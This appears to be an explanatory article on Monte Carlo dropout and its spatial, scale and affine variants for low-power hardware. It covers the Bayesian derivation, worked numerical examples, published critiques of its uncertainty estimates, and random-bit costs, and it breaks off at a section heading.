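# Monte Carlo dropout and its spatial, scale and affine variants

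## Dropout, uncertainty and the layers involved

Monte Carlo (MC) dropout is a method for estimating how far to trust a neural network's prediction. Ordinary dropout, which is older, switches off randomly chosen units of a network during training so that the network copes better with data it has not seen. MC dropout keeps doing this after training. The same input is run through the network T times, and each run, called a forward pass, uses a different random selection of units. The average of the T outputs is the prediction, and their spread is a measure of uncertainty. Gal and Ghahramani (2016) named the method in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* and justified it as approximate Bayesian inference. MC dropout needs a fresh random bit for almost every unit in every pass, which burdens small, low-power chips. The spatial, scale and affine variants need far fewer random bits.

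### One answer, often too confident

An image classifier computes one number, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one, giving a class with logit z_c the value exp(z_c) / Σ exp(z_k), where the sum runs over all classes. Ordinary training gives each weight a single value, so the same image always produces the same softmax values. The largest of these can be mistaken for the network's confidence.

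Gal and Ghahramani trained LeNet, a small image classifier, on the MNIST collection of handwritten digits and then tested it on twelve images of a 1, each rotated further than the last. The network labelled the first five images 1, the next two 5 and the last five 7. It has no class for a digit lying on its side, so the softmax always divides all the probability among the ten digits. When Gal and Ghahramani ran each image 100 times with dropout on, the logits of the competing digits in the middle images scattered so widely that their ranges overlapped. A single pass does not show this scatter, and its softmax output can still be close to 1.

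Softmax confidence tends to be too high partly because softmax exponentiates the logits. With two classes, a logit lead of 3 gives the leading class 95% of the probability, and a lead of 5 gives it more than 99%. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports that a digit classifier had an average confidence of 91% on random noise. But in a random pair of one real digit and one noise image, the digit had the higher confidence about 90% of the time. Softmax values are therefore poor as percentages but fairly good for ranking inputs, and methods that take more computation, including MC dropout, need to outperform softmax confidence as a baseline.

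Whether a neural network is overconfident depends partly on its design. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared several generations of image classifiers and found that older designs, such as ResNet, were overconfident. Newer ones, such as ConvNeXt, were underconfident on familiar data, meaning they were right more often than their probabilities implied. On distorted or unfamiliar images, the older designs became even more overconfident. Most experiments with the dropout variants use older designs, including ResNet, so overconfidence remains a concern in those experiments.

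*Scale-Dropout* (Ahmed, Danouchi and colleagues, 2023) separates two kinds of uncertainty. Data (aleatoric) uncertainty comes from noise in the data, and collecting more data does not remove it. A scrawl halfway between a 1 and a 7 stays ambiguous however many digits the network trains on. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge of the right model, and more data can reduce it. Uncertainty about a sideways 1 is epistemic, since adding rotated digits to the training set would settle most of the doubt. A single softmax output can express data uncertainty by giving 1 and 7 half the probability each, but it cannot show that another set of weights, equally well supported by the training data, would have given a different answer. MC dropout is an attempt to recover that information.

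### Dropout as a training method

Geoffrey Hinton's group introduced dropout in 2012, and *Dropout* (Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues, 2014) is the standard account of it. Dropout is meant to reduce overfitting, where a large network fits its training examples closely but does worse on new ones. Averaging the predictions of many different networks is a known remedy, but running many large networks is slow. Dropout imitates such an average within one network. For each training example, it draws a dropout mask, a set of random zeros and ones, and removes the units that receive a zero, leaving a "thinned" network. A layer of N units has 2^N possible thinned versions, all sharing the same weights. Because any unit may be removed, units cannot come to depend on particular other units. *Dropout* calls this kind of dependence co-adaptation.

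Labach, Salehinejad and Valaee (2019), in *Survey of Dropout Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, write the output of a layer during training as

y = f(Wx) ∘ m, with each mᵢ equal to 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise.

Here x is the layer's input, W its weights, f its activation function and ∘ element-wise multiplication. The drop probability p is the probability that a unit is set to zero, though some papers, including Gal and Ghahramani's, use p for the probability of keeping it. The original recommendation was p = 0.2 for the input layer and p = 0.5 for hidden layers, with no dropout on the output.

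After training, standard practice switches dropout off and uses

y = (1 − p) f(Wx).

The factor 1 − p keeps each unit's average contribution the same as in training. With p = 0.5, a unit that outputs 4 when present contributed 2 on average during training, so the full network should also pass on 2. (Many implementations divide by 1 − p during training instead, which has the same effect.) Dropout is switched off for prediction because a pass with a random mask uses only one randomly chosen thinned network, and a second pass may give a different answer. Averaging many passes would reduce this variation but take many times the computation, whereas the scaled full network approximates the average in one pass. For a network with a single hidden layer and a softmax output, the scaled network corresponds exactly to a geometric mean over all the thinned networks; with more layers it is an approximation.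 However, this single pass does not show how much the thinned networks disagree, which is the information MC dropout uses.

### Measuring predictions and their uncertainty

Accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier labels correctly. Much of the work on the variants measures it on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, where guessing would score 10%.

Semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel, needs a stricter measure than pixel accuracy, which can be high even for a poor model when most of the image is background. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the area where the predicted and true regions overlap by the total area they cover. If a network marks 100 pixels as tumour, the true tumour has 80 and the two share 60, the union is 120 pixels and the IoU is 0.5. In *Scale-Dropout*, a conventional 32-bit network for breast ultrasound scans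 labelled 97.47% of pixels correctly but had an IoU of only 67.65%.

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) evaluates the predicted probabilities as well as the label. For N test inputs it is −(1/N) Σ log qᵢ, where qᵢ is the probability the model assigned to the correct class of input i. An input whose correct class has probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the total before averaging, and one whose correct class has probability 0.01 adds about 4.6, so confident mistakes increase NLL sharply. A lower NLL is better on familiar data.

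Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the observed rate of correct answers. Among predictions made with 80% confidence, about 80% should be right. To compute it, one sorts the predictions into bins by confidence and takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|,

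where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b. Hekler and colleagues use 15 bins with equally many predictions in each. Since the formula takes absolute values, ECE does not distinguish too much confidence from too little. ConvNeXt had an ECE of 0.094 through underconfidence, against 0.038 for the Vision Transformer, an older and less accurate model. ConvNeXt's error fell to 0.016 after temperature scaling, a correction that divides all logits by one fitted constant. Calibration on familiar data can thus be cheap to repair. The repair is less dependable on strongly shifted data, where Hekler and colleagues found that such corrections sometimes made matters worse.

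Out-of-distribution (OOD) data are inputs from a different source than the training data, such as house numbers or pure noise given to a network trained on CIFAR-10. The OOD detection rate is the share of such inputs that a rule flags as OOD, so it depends on the rule. *Scale-Dropout* (Ahmed et al.) takes a low percentile, described as the tenth, of each class's softmax outputs over all T passes, and flags the image if this value is below 0.95 for every class. With 20 passes, an image avoids being flagged only if some class reaches 0.95 in roughly 18 of them. *Spatial-SpinDrop* (Ahmed, Danouchi et al., 2023) sets the threshold at 0.9 and gives a formula that averages the passes before taking the percentile. For affine dropout, *Enhancing Reliability of Neural Networks at the Edge* (Ahmed, Danouchi et al., 2024) flags inputs whose NLL exceeds a threshold such as the average on the test set.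 NLL as usually defined requires the correct label, which a device in the field does not have, so this rule suits laboratory tests better than deployment.

Detection rates from the three papers are therefore not directly comparable. A rule that flagged every image would also have a 100% detection rate, so the rate means little without the share of familiar images that the rule flags by mistake.

### Convolution and normalization

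Image networks consist largely of convolutional layers. The input to such a layer is a stack of C_in feature maps, two-dimensional grids of numbers, one for each channel. For a colour photograph entering the first layer, the channels are red, green and blue; deeper in the network they are patterns that training has found useful. A window of K × K positions, where K is the kernel size, slides across all the input maps together. At each stop the layer multiplies the numbers under the window by a matching set of weights, the kernel, and adds up the products. The sums from all stops form one output feature map, and a separate kernel produces each of the C_out output maps. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Normalization Techniques in Training DNNs*, write the value of output map k at position δ as

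H(k, δ) = Σᵢ Σ_τ W(k, i, τ) · X(i, δ + τ),

where i runs over the input channels and τ over the positions inside the window. The weights do not depend on δ, so the layer looks for the same pattern everywhere in the image. The hardware estimates in *Spatial-SpinDrop* assume a layer with K = 3, C_in = 256 and C_out = 512. Each output value there is a sum of 3 × 3 × 256 = 2,304 products, and the layer holds about 1.18 million weights.

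Neighbouring values in a feature map tend to be similar, so when ordinary dropout deletes one value, the values around it still carry much the same information. This weakens dropout, and Labach and colleagues report that dropping scattered pixels has little effect in convolutional layers.

A normalization layer often follows the convolution. It brings the values to a standard range, which makes deep networks easier to train, in two steps:

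x̂ = (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε), then y = γx̂ + β.

The first step subtracts a mean μ and divides by a standard deviation, with a tiny constant ε to avoid division by zero. The values 2, 4 and 6 become about −1.22, 0 and 1.22. The second step is an affine transformation, which multiplies each value by γ and adds β. The network learns γ and β along with its other parameters, usually one pair for each channel, and so regains some of the freedom that the first step removed. In the work on affine dropout, γ and β are the weights and biases of the normalization layer. With γ = 2 and β = 1, the three values become about −1.45, 1 and 3.45.

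Normalization methods differ in which values they use to compute μ and σ². Batch normalization computes them for each channel over all positions of all images in a mini-batch, the small group of examples processed together in training. It also keeps running averages of both, which it uses as fixed constants after training. Layer normalization computes the mean and variance over all channels and positions of one input, and recomputes them in every forward pass, both during and after training. Group normalization does the same for groups of channels, and instance normalization for each channel separately.

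In MC dropout, batch normalization applies the same constants in all T passes, even when a random mask changes a layer's sums. Per-input normalization recomputes its mean and variance from the changed values, so it can cancel part of the change.

### Binary networks and computation-in-memory

Ahmed and colleagues designed their methods for hardware that saves resources in two ways. One is to use binary neural networks, whose weights, and often activations, are only +1 or −1. Replacing 32-bit numbers with single bits cuts the memory needed for weights by a factor of about 32. The product of two such values is +1 if they agree and −1 if they differ, so a simple logic gate and a counter can compute a weighted sum.

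The price is that binarization keeps only the sign of each weight. Suppose a kernel contained the weights 0.3, −0.1 and 0.2. Their binary versions are +1, −1 and +1, far too large and all of equal size. Multiplying the result by 0.2 amounts to using 0.2, −0.2 and 0.2, which is much closer to the originals. This is the purpose of the scale vector α, a list of ordinary real-valued multipliers, one for each output channel. A binary layer in *Scale-Dropout* computes

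z = (sign(W) ⊗ sign(x) + b) ⊙ α,

where ⊗ is the binary convolution, b the layer's biases and ⊙ multiplication channel by channel. The network learns α in training. For a layer with 512 output channels that means 512 extra numbers, very few beside its million or so binary weights.

Binary networks usually remain somewhat less accurate than 32-bit ones. *Scale-Dropout* lists ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 93.0% accuracy with 32-bit numbers and 91.5% with IR-Net, a method for training binary networks. For the smaller ResNet-20, accuracy falls from 91.7% to 85.4%. For segmentation, Ahmed and colleagues keep the weights binary but use 4-bit activations.

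The other saving comes from computation-in-memory. An ordinary processor spends much of its time and energy fetching weights from a separate memory. Computation-in-memory hardware multiplies inputs by weights inside the memory array that stores them. The array is a grid of wires with a memory cell at each crossing, and each cell's electrical conductance represents a weight. Inputs enter as voltages along the rows. Each cell passes a current proportional to voltage times conductance, and the currents in each column add up to the weighted sum. A converter turns this sum into a digital number, and digital circuits then apply biases and normalization. One common layout unrolls each convolution kernel into a column, which would take 2,304 rows and 512 columns for the layer described above. These memory cells hold few reliable levels, so binary weights suit them well. Dropout needs randomness,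 but the multiplication is deterministic, so these designs add magnetic circuits to generate it, which take up area and use energy.

Spatial, scale and affine dropout need fewer random bits than standard dropout because each bit controls many units. In spatial dropout, one bit determines whether a whole feature map is removed. In scale dropout, it determines whether a layer's scale vector is replaced by ones. Affine dropout uses two bits for a normalization layer, one to replace its weights with ones and another to replace its biases with zeros.

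## How dropout at test time approximates a Bayesian posterior

MC dropout averages a network's predictions over random dropout masks. A Bayesian analysis averages them over all possible weight settings, giving more influence to settings that agree well with the training data. Gal and Ghahramani argued that the average over masks approximates the average over weights, and that ordinary dropout training already does the fitting this approximation requires. Critics have objected to several steps of the argument, and their objections affect how far one can trust the spread of predictions across masks as a measure of uncertainty.

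### The average over all possible weights

Write ω for all the weights of a network, X for the training inputs and Y for their correct outputs. P(·) stands for a probability or a probability density, to keep it apart from the drop probability p. The analysis starts from a prior P(ω), which describes how plausible different weights are before any data arrive. The likelihood P(Y | X, ω) is the probability of the observed outputs if the weights were ω. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior:

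P(ω | X, Y) = P(Y | X, ω) P(ω) / P(Y | X).

To predict the output y\* for a new input x\*, one weights the prediction of every possible network by its posterior probability:

P(y\* | x\*, X, Y) = ∫ P(y\* | x\*, ω) P(ω | X, Y) dω.

This integral has no closed-form solution for a neural network, and computing it by brute force is infeasible. Trying only ten values for each weight in a network of 100 weights gives 10^100 combinations. The denominator P(Y | X) is also an integral over all the weights, so it has the same problem.

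For regression, Gal and Ghahramani assume that the true output is normally distributed around the network's output ŷ with variance 1/τ, where τ is the noise precision. The prior gives each weight a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/l², where l is the length-scale. A longer length-scale keeps weights closer to zero and favours smoother functions.

Variational inference avoids the integral by replacing the posterior with the closest member, q(ω), of a simpler family of distributions. A common family gives each weight its own normal distribution, which doubles the number of parameters because training has to find a mean and a variance for every weight. Gal and Ghahramani chose a family that adds no parameters. Their original derivation uses Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions. *Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks with Bernoulli Approximate Variational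 Inference* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) gives a shorter derivation that starts from a prior on the weights of an ordinary network.

### Random bits as a distribution over weights

For each layer i, the family consists of matrices of the form

Wᵢ = Mᵢ · diag(zᵢ), with each bit zᵢⱼ equal to 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise.

Mᵢ is the matrix learned in training. Multiplying it by diag(zᵢ), a diagonal matrix of random bits, keeps each column or sets it to zero. For example, if M has the rows (2, −1) and (0.5, 3) and the bits are 1 and 0, then W has the rows (2, 0) and (0.5, 0). Column j contains all the weights that carry the output of unit j into the layer, so setting it to zero has the same effect as dropping that unit. Each draw from q is therefore one thinned network.

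This family is very restricted because each weight can only be zero or its entry in M, and all the weights in a column are set to zero together. A layer with K inputs has up to 2^K possible weight matrices, but only the entries of M are fitted to the data. For convolutional layers, the 2015 paper uses a separate bit for each kernel at each position, which amounts to element-wise dropout on the layer's output.

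### From the variational objective to dropout training

The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(q ‖ P) = E_q[log q(ω) − log P(ω)], where E_q is the average over random draws from q. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Nobody can compute the divergence between q and the posterior directly, because the posterior is unknown. But the following identity holds for any q:

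log P(Y | X) = { E_q[log P(Y | X, ω)] − KL(q(ω) ‖ P(ω)) } + KL(q(ω) ‖ P(ω | X, Y)).

The left side does not depend on q. Raising the expression in braces, known as the evidence lower bound, must therefore lower the divergence from the posterior by the same amount. The braces contain only the likelihood and the prior, which are both known. Reversing the sign gives an objective to minimize:

L = −Σₙ E_q[log P(yₙ | xₙ, ω)] + KL(q(ω) ‖ P(ω)).

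The sum over training examples becomes the usual loss for training with dropout. Averaging over all masks is too slow, so Gal and Ghahramani draw one random mask for each example and use −log P(yₙ | xₙ, ω̂ₙ), where ω̂ₙ are the weights left by the mask. This estimate is noisy but correct on average. With normally distributed noise, the estimate is the thinned network's scaled squared error, (τ/2)‖yₙ − ŷₙ‖², plus a constant. In classification, it is the negative log of the softmax value for the correct class.

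The divergence from the prior turns into weight decay, a common penalty of λ times the sum of the squared weights. For a single weight w, the negative log of the prior density is l²w²/2 plus a constant. Under q, the weight equals m with probability 1 − p and 0 with probability p, so the average of w² is (1 − p)m² and the average penalty is (1 − p)l²m²/2. The rest of the divergence depends on p but not on M, so it does not affect training as long as p is fixed. (It also contains an infinite constant, which is the subject of an objection discussed below.)

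Adding the two parts and dividing by τN, where N is the number of training examples, gives

L / (τN) = (1/N) Σₙ ½‖yₙ − ŷₙ‖² + Σᵢ [(1 − p)l² / (2τN)] ‖Mᵢ‖² + constant,

where ‖Mᵢ‖² is the sum of the squared entries of Mᵢ. This is dropout training with weight decay, provided that

λ = (1 − p)l² / (2τN), or equivalently τ = (1 − p)l² / (2Nλ).

In Gal and Ghahramani's notation, where p is the probability of keeping a unit, the last formula is τ = pl²/(2Nλ). With N = 1,000, p = 0.9, l = 1 and λ = 0.0001, the noise precision τ is 4.5 and the noise variance is about 0.22. If the data set doubles while λ stays the same, τ falls to 2.25, which implies noisier measurements even though the measurements are no noisier than before. Halving λ keeps τ constant. Under the Bayesian reading, weight decay therefore expresses assumptions about noise and smoothness, and its proper value depends on the amount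 of data. For classification, Gal and Ghahramani set τ to 1.

Monte Carlo dropout is practical because a network already trained with dropout needs no retraining. If only some layers use dropout, the weights in the other layers stay fixed, so the average covers only part of the uncertainty about the weights.

### Mean and variance over T passes

With q in place of the posterior, the integral for a prediction becomes an average over masks, and T random passes estimate it. For a single numerical output, with ŷₜ the result of pass t,

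mean ≈ (1/T) Σₜ ŷₜ,

variance ≈ 1/τ + (1/T) Σₜ ŷₜ² − mean².

The term 1/τ represents data uncertainty, the noise that would remain even if the right weights were known. The other two terms together are the variance of the T outputs, which represents epistemic uncertainty.

A layer with two inputs and one output is small enough to work out by hand. Let the inputs be 1 and 2 and the learned weights 3 and 2, so that the inputs contribute 3 and 4 to the output. With p = 0.2, there are four possible results:

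| Inputs kept | Output | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| both | 7 | 0.64 |
| second only | 4 | 0.16 |
| first only | 3 | 0.16 |
| neither | 0 | 0.04 |

The exact mean is 5.6 and the exact variance over masks is 4. Five passes might return 7, 7, 4, 7 and 3. Their mean is 5.6 and the mean of their squares is 34.4, so the estimated variance is 34.4 − 31.36 = 3.04. With τ = 4, the noise adds 1/τ = 0.25, which brings the total to 3.29, compared with an exact value of 4.25. A few passes can therefore give a good estimate of the mean but a rough estimate of the variance.

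Standard dropout would multiply the full output of 7 by 0.8 and also get 5.6. The two results differ once a nonlinear function follows. Suppose the next unit subtracts 5 and replaces negative results with zero. It returns 2 when both inputs are present and 0 otherwise, so the average over masks is 0.64 × 2 = 1.28. The single scaled pass gives 5.6 − 5 = 0.6. MC dropout can therefore change the prediction as well as provide a spread.

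In classification, each pass produces a probability, and the same formulas apply without the noise term. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), an astronomy paper, averages the probabilities pₙ from N masks to get p̄ and uses their variance, (1/N) Σₙ (pₙ − p̄)², as the epistemic part of the uncertainty.

### The early experiments

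Gal and Ghahramani first trained networks with four or five hidden layers of 1,024 units on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide from Mauna Loa in Hawaii, then tested predictions well beyond the last measurement. Standard dropout gave a confident but wrong value, while MC dropout gave a wrong value with a wide spread. The spread kept growing away from the data with the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative values with zero, but stayed bounded with tanh, which levels off at both ends. The plots used 1,000 passes, though ten gave a reasonable estimate.

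Their main comparison tested dropout against an earlier variational method (VI) and probabilistic backpropagation (PBP), which also approximates a distribution over weights. It used ten regression data sets with between 308 and 515,345 examples. The networks were small, with 50 hidden units and low drop probabilities of 0.05 or 0.005. An automated search chose τ on held-out data. Most results are averages over 20 random splits into training and test data. The root mean squared error (RMSE) measures the typical size of an error. The test log-likelihood is the negative of NLL, so higher is better. It also penalizes uncertainty that is too small or too large.

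| Data set (examples) | RMSE, VI | RMSE, PBP | RMSE, MC dropout | RMSE, MC dropout trained 10 times longer | Log-likelihood, PBP | Log-likelihood, MC dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing (506) | 4.32 | 3.01 | 2.97 | 2.80 | −2.57 | −2.46 |
| Energy efficiency (768) | 2.65 | 1.80 | 1.66 | 1.09 | −2.04 | −1.99 |
| Yacht hydrodynamics (308) | 6.89 | 1.02 | 1.11 | 0.72 | −1.63 | −1.55 |
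| Protein structure (45,730) | 4.84 | 4.73 | 4.36 | 4.27 | −2.97 | −2.89 |

MC dropout had the best log-likelihood on all ten datasets, but its RMSE results are less convincing. On Boston housing it differed from PBP by only 0.04, with standard errors of 0.19 for MC dropout and 0.18 for PBP. In an October 2016 update, Gal and Ghahramani added results from longer training, which improved RMSE on the energy dataset by 0.57, four times the original lead over PBP. The table therefore partly reflects how long each network trained. Repeating the Boston experiment without dropout (p = 0) tested its effect more directly. RMSE rose from 2.97 to 3.07 and log-likelihood fell from −2.46 to −2.59, a modest loss.

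The 2015 paper on convolutional networks compared the accuracy of LeNet on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with dropout after every layer, only in the fully connected layers at the end, or nowhere. With dropout after every layer, the single scaled pass performed very badly, while averaging 50 passes through the same trained network gave the lowest error of all the combinations. This fits the hand-worked example, since the scaled pass can depart from the true average at each additional nonlinear layer. When trained on a quarter of MNIST (15,000 images), the conventional network began to overfit, but the network with dropout everywhere did not. With 1,875 images, both overfitted.

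The gains were much smaller for stronger networks that already used dropout in the conventional way. Averaging 100 passes lowered the CIFAR-10 error of Network in Network from 10.43% to 10.27%. A deeply supervised network's error fell from 9.37% to 9.32%, and from 7.95% to 7.71% when it was trained on augmented images. The largest of these gains is 24 images out of 10,000. Twenty passes were enough to improve the error by more than one standard deviation over repeated tests. The same models showed no improvement on ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs. These tests measured only classification error, so they do not establish that the spread is a good measure of uncertainty.

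### More data, but the same spread

Epistemic uncertainty should shrink as data accumulate, but in MC dropout the user usually fixes the drop probability in advance. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proved that copying every training example any number of times leaves the distribution of dropout's predictions, and therefore their spread, unchanged. The training loss is an average over examples, so the copies do not change which weights minimize it, and they do not change the fixed drop probability.

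Osband and colleagues call the lemma "somewhat contrived", and it does assume a fixed weight decay. Under the Bayesian reading λ should fall as N grows. A model with one weight shows that this correction is not enough. Let y = wx plus noise of variance 1, with a true slope of 2 and a prior with l = 1. Dropout replaces w by m with probability 1 − p and by 0 with probability p. For an input x, the passes then have variance

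x²m²p(1 − p).

The sample size enters only through m, which approaches 2 as data accumulate. Suppose that all training inputs are 1 or −1 and that the noise averages out. The objective is then smallest at m = 2N/(N + 1), while the exact posterior for the slope is a bell curve with variance 1/(N + 1). For p = 0.1 and x = 3, the variances of the prediction, leaving out the noise, are:

| Training examples | Exact Bayesian variance | MC dropout variance |
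|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.82 | 2.68 |
| 100 | 0.089 | 3.18 |
| 10,000 | 0.0009 | 3.24 |

The dropout variance even rises slightly with more data, because the prior pulls m towards zero less. The mean is also wrong, settling at 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 with unlimited data when the correct value is 6.

The shape of the dropout distribution is also wrong. After 10,000 examples, the exact posterior has a narrow peak near 2 and effectively excludes a slope of zero, but dropout still uses a slope of zero in one pass out of ten. The dropout distribution has two peaks because of the choice of approximating family, so several clusters among the T outputs need not mean that the data support several explanations. *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (Le Folgoc et al., 2021) raises the doubt more generally.

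A large network can produce a less variable output than a single weight by spreading the output across many units. If 100 units each contributed 0.06 to an output of 6, the variance at p = 0.1 would be about 0.03 instead of 3.24. Training encourages this because a noisy output raises the squared error. But the resulting spread depends on the width of the layer and the size of the weights, and is not guaranteed to track the amount of evidence.

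The problem is most serious for reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error and has to know which actions still need exploring. Gal and Ghahramani's own experiment suggests this. Their simulated agent ran one random pass before each move and took the action that looked best, with p fixed at 0.1. Its average reward passed 1 after 25 batches of training, while an agent using a standard exploration rule took 175 batches. After about 1,000 batches it seemed to stop improving, which they attributed to its still sampling random moves.

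### Learning the drop probability

The natural reply is to let the data determine p. Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, accepted that a fixed p is a defect, since the network can then lower its uncertainty only by shrinking weights that it needs for fitting the data. Their remedy restores the part of the divergence that drops out of training when p is constant. For a layer with K inputs, the divergence from the prior is, up to a constant,

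(1 − p)l²‖M‖²/2 − K·H(p), with H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

H(p) is the entropy of a random bit and is largest at p = 0.5. Minimizing the divergence therefore pulls p towards 0.5, more strongly in wide layers. The training loss pulls p the other way because random masks worsen the fit. Since the divergence is divided by N in the objective, more data weaken the pull towards 0.5 and p can fall.

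Training adjusts parameters by following derivatives, and a bit that jumps from 0 to 1 has no useful derivative with respect to p. Gal and colleagues replace it with a smooth approximation,

z̃ = sigmoid( [log p − log(1 − p) + log u − log(1 − u)] / t ),

where u is a random number between 0 and 1, t is a small constant such as 0.1, and the sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The layer multiplies the unit's value by 1 − z̃. For p = 0.2 and u = 0.9, z̃ is about 0.9997 and the unit practically disappears. For u = 0.5, z̃ is about 0.000001 and the unit stays. The switch happens at u = 0.8, so about a fifth of all draws remove the unit, as they should.

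*Deep Insights*, a chapter of Gal's doctoral thesis, analyses the linear case exactly and shows that as the number of examples goes to infinity, the best drop probability goes to zero and the approximate posterior shrinks to a single point. This removes the failure in the one-weight example, at least in the limit. For deep networks, the evidence is experimental. Gal and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers of 1,024 units on noisy points from a straight line. With 10 points, the learned drop probabilities were near 0.5 in every layer. With 10,000 points, they were between 0.2 and 0.4, and the epistemic uncertainty had fallen. In an experiment on balancing a pendulum, the drop probability also fell as the agent collected data, and the agent matched the reward of a version with the probability fixed at 0.1.

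Accuracy changed little in street-scene segmentation, where a network's IoU was 65.8% without dropout, 67.2% with MC dropout at a hand-tuned p of 0.2, and 67.4% with MC dropout and a learned p. Calibration also improved. The larger benefit was easier tuning, since learning p replaces a search that retrains the whole network for each candidate value.

Learning p does not always help. In one set of *Deep Insights* experiments, the evidence lower bound was a good guide to choosing p when the noise precision τ was 20 or 50. With τ = 10, the bound was higher for p = 0.5 than for no dropout, although p = 0.5 gave a worse test log-likelihood. One explanation in the paper is that p is part of the model, so changing p changes the quantity that the bound approximates. Osband and colleagues also object that Concrete Dropout has no guarantee of how closely or how quickly it approaches exact inference.

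Many users still set p by hand. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023), a tutorial, describes the drop probability as a value that the user chooses. *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026) used a grid search, found the best accuracy at drop probabilities between 8% and 18%, and chose 12.5% for the final model because it maximized accuracy. A value of p chosen for accuracy may not give the spread of predictions that best reflects the model's uncertainty.

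### An infinite divergence

Another objection is that the divergence from the prior is infinite for every choice of M. Dropout's distribution q gives a positive probability to single points, such as a weight of exactly zero, but a normal prior is continuous and gives every single point a probability of zero. The divergence depends on the logarithm of the ratio between the two, which here is a positive number divided by zero. Taken literally, no member of the family is closer to the posterior than any other, so minimizing the objective cannot determine M.

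Gal and Ghahramani address this in the appendix to their paper by replacing each point with a very narrow bell curve with standard deviation σ. This makes the divergence finite, though they acknowledge that it goes to infinity as σ goes to zero. They argue that on a computer σ can be as small as the smallest difference the machine can represent. The term that would go to infinity is then a large constant, which doesn't affect which M is best.

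That is enough for training the weights but not for every other use of the bound. *Deep Insights* points out that with a tiny fixed σ, choosing the length-scale l by maximizing the bound would lead to an enormous l and a model that ignores the data. The chapter proposes a prior that is itself discrete, over the finite set of numbers a computer can store. The divergence is then finite, and its derivatives with respect to M and p are unchanged, so training does not change.

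This restores the derivation of weight decay, but the new divergence contains the term −log|Δw|, where |Δw| is the spacing of the allowed values. This term grows without limit as the spacing shrinks, so the size of the divergence depends on the machine's number format. The divergence can still be used to rank different matrices M within the family, but it does not meaningfully measure how close the best of them is to the true posterior.

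### Gaps between clusters of data

If the training examples form two clusters, a good method should be less certain in the gap between them. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong and Burt, 2019) proves that MC dropout in a ReLU network with one hidden layer sometimes cannot do this, and that an approximation with a separate Gaussian for each weight has a similar limitation.

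A short calculation shows why. With dropout on the hidden units, the output is Σₖ zₖvₖ max(0, wₖx + bₖ), where wₖ and bₖ are the weight and bias of hidden unit k and vₖ is its weight in the output. The bits are independent, so the variance over masks is

p(1 − p) Σₖ vₖ² max(0, wₖx + bₖ)².

Each term is zero on one side of a threshold and rises like half a parabola on the other. Such curves are convex, meaning that between any two of their points they never rise above the straight line joining them, and a sum of convex curves is also convex. So for any choice of weights and p, if the variance is 0.1 at x = −1 and at x = 1, it cannot exceed 0.1 anywhere between them, even if x = 0 is far from every training example.

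Foong and Burt found strong evidence that exact Bayesian inference does not have this problem, so it comes from the approximation rather than the network. They also proved that with more layers, the dropout family does contain distributions with flexible uncertainty. But training does not necessarily find them, and similar failures persisted in their experiments with deeper networks. The result therefore suggests that the problem can occur in deep image classifiers, but does not prove that it will.

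### Where MC dropout stands

Deep ensembles, the best-known alternative, consist of several networks trained separately from different random starting weights. The disagreement among their predictions measures the uncertainty. This disagreement can shrink with more data because no drop probability fixes it in advance. Osband and colleagues add a fixed random function to each network, which keeps the predictions different where data are missing. They show that, when the networks are trained on noisy copies of the training data, this method gives the exact posterior in linear models with normal noise. An ensemble needs a separate training run and a separate set of weights in memory for each network, whereas MC dropout needs only one of each.

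The criticism had experimental support by 2022, when *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* reported that several papers had found other approaches that outperformed MC dropout. The title of *Unreliable Uncertainty Estimates with Monte Carlo Dropout* (2025) shows that the dispute continues. MC dropout is still used, including in the two astronomy papers from 2026, one of which describes it as easy to implement and requiring little computation.

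The derivation gives a reason to expect useful uncertainty estimates from dropout, but it does not guarantee that they are accurate. Gal and Ghahramani state in their appendix that the method is not calibrated. A standard deviation of 5 may be unusually large for one model and unusually small for another, so they suggest comparing each new value with the spread on the training data. Experiments on calibration and on unfamiliar data are therefore needed to determine whether a particular variant of dropout measures uncertainty well.

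Prediction time also depends on the machine. Gal and Ghahramani note that the T passes can run at the same time, for instance by giving a graphics processor T copies of one input, so MC dropout then takes no longer than a single pass. *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* objects that this may be impossible where resources are limited. A small device may have to run the passes one after another, with new random bits for each.

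## How many random numbers are needed and what they cost

In MC dropout, the number of random draws per prediction determines the energy spent on generating randomness. The number of random-bit generators on the chip determines the area they occupy and, together with the number of draws, the time they take. The number of distinct masks a scheme can produce limits how many different answers the T passes can give.

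Hardware papers often treat the number of random bits and the number of generators as the same. In *NeuSpin*, an overview of their project on magnetic hardware for Bayesian networks, Ahmed, Danouchi and colleagues (2024) equate the number of generators in conventional MC dropout with the number of units in the network. That holds only if every unit has its own generator. A single generator could produce all the bits one after another, but slowly.

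### Counting the draws in one layer

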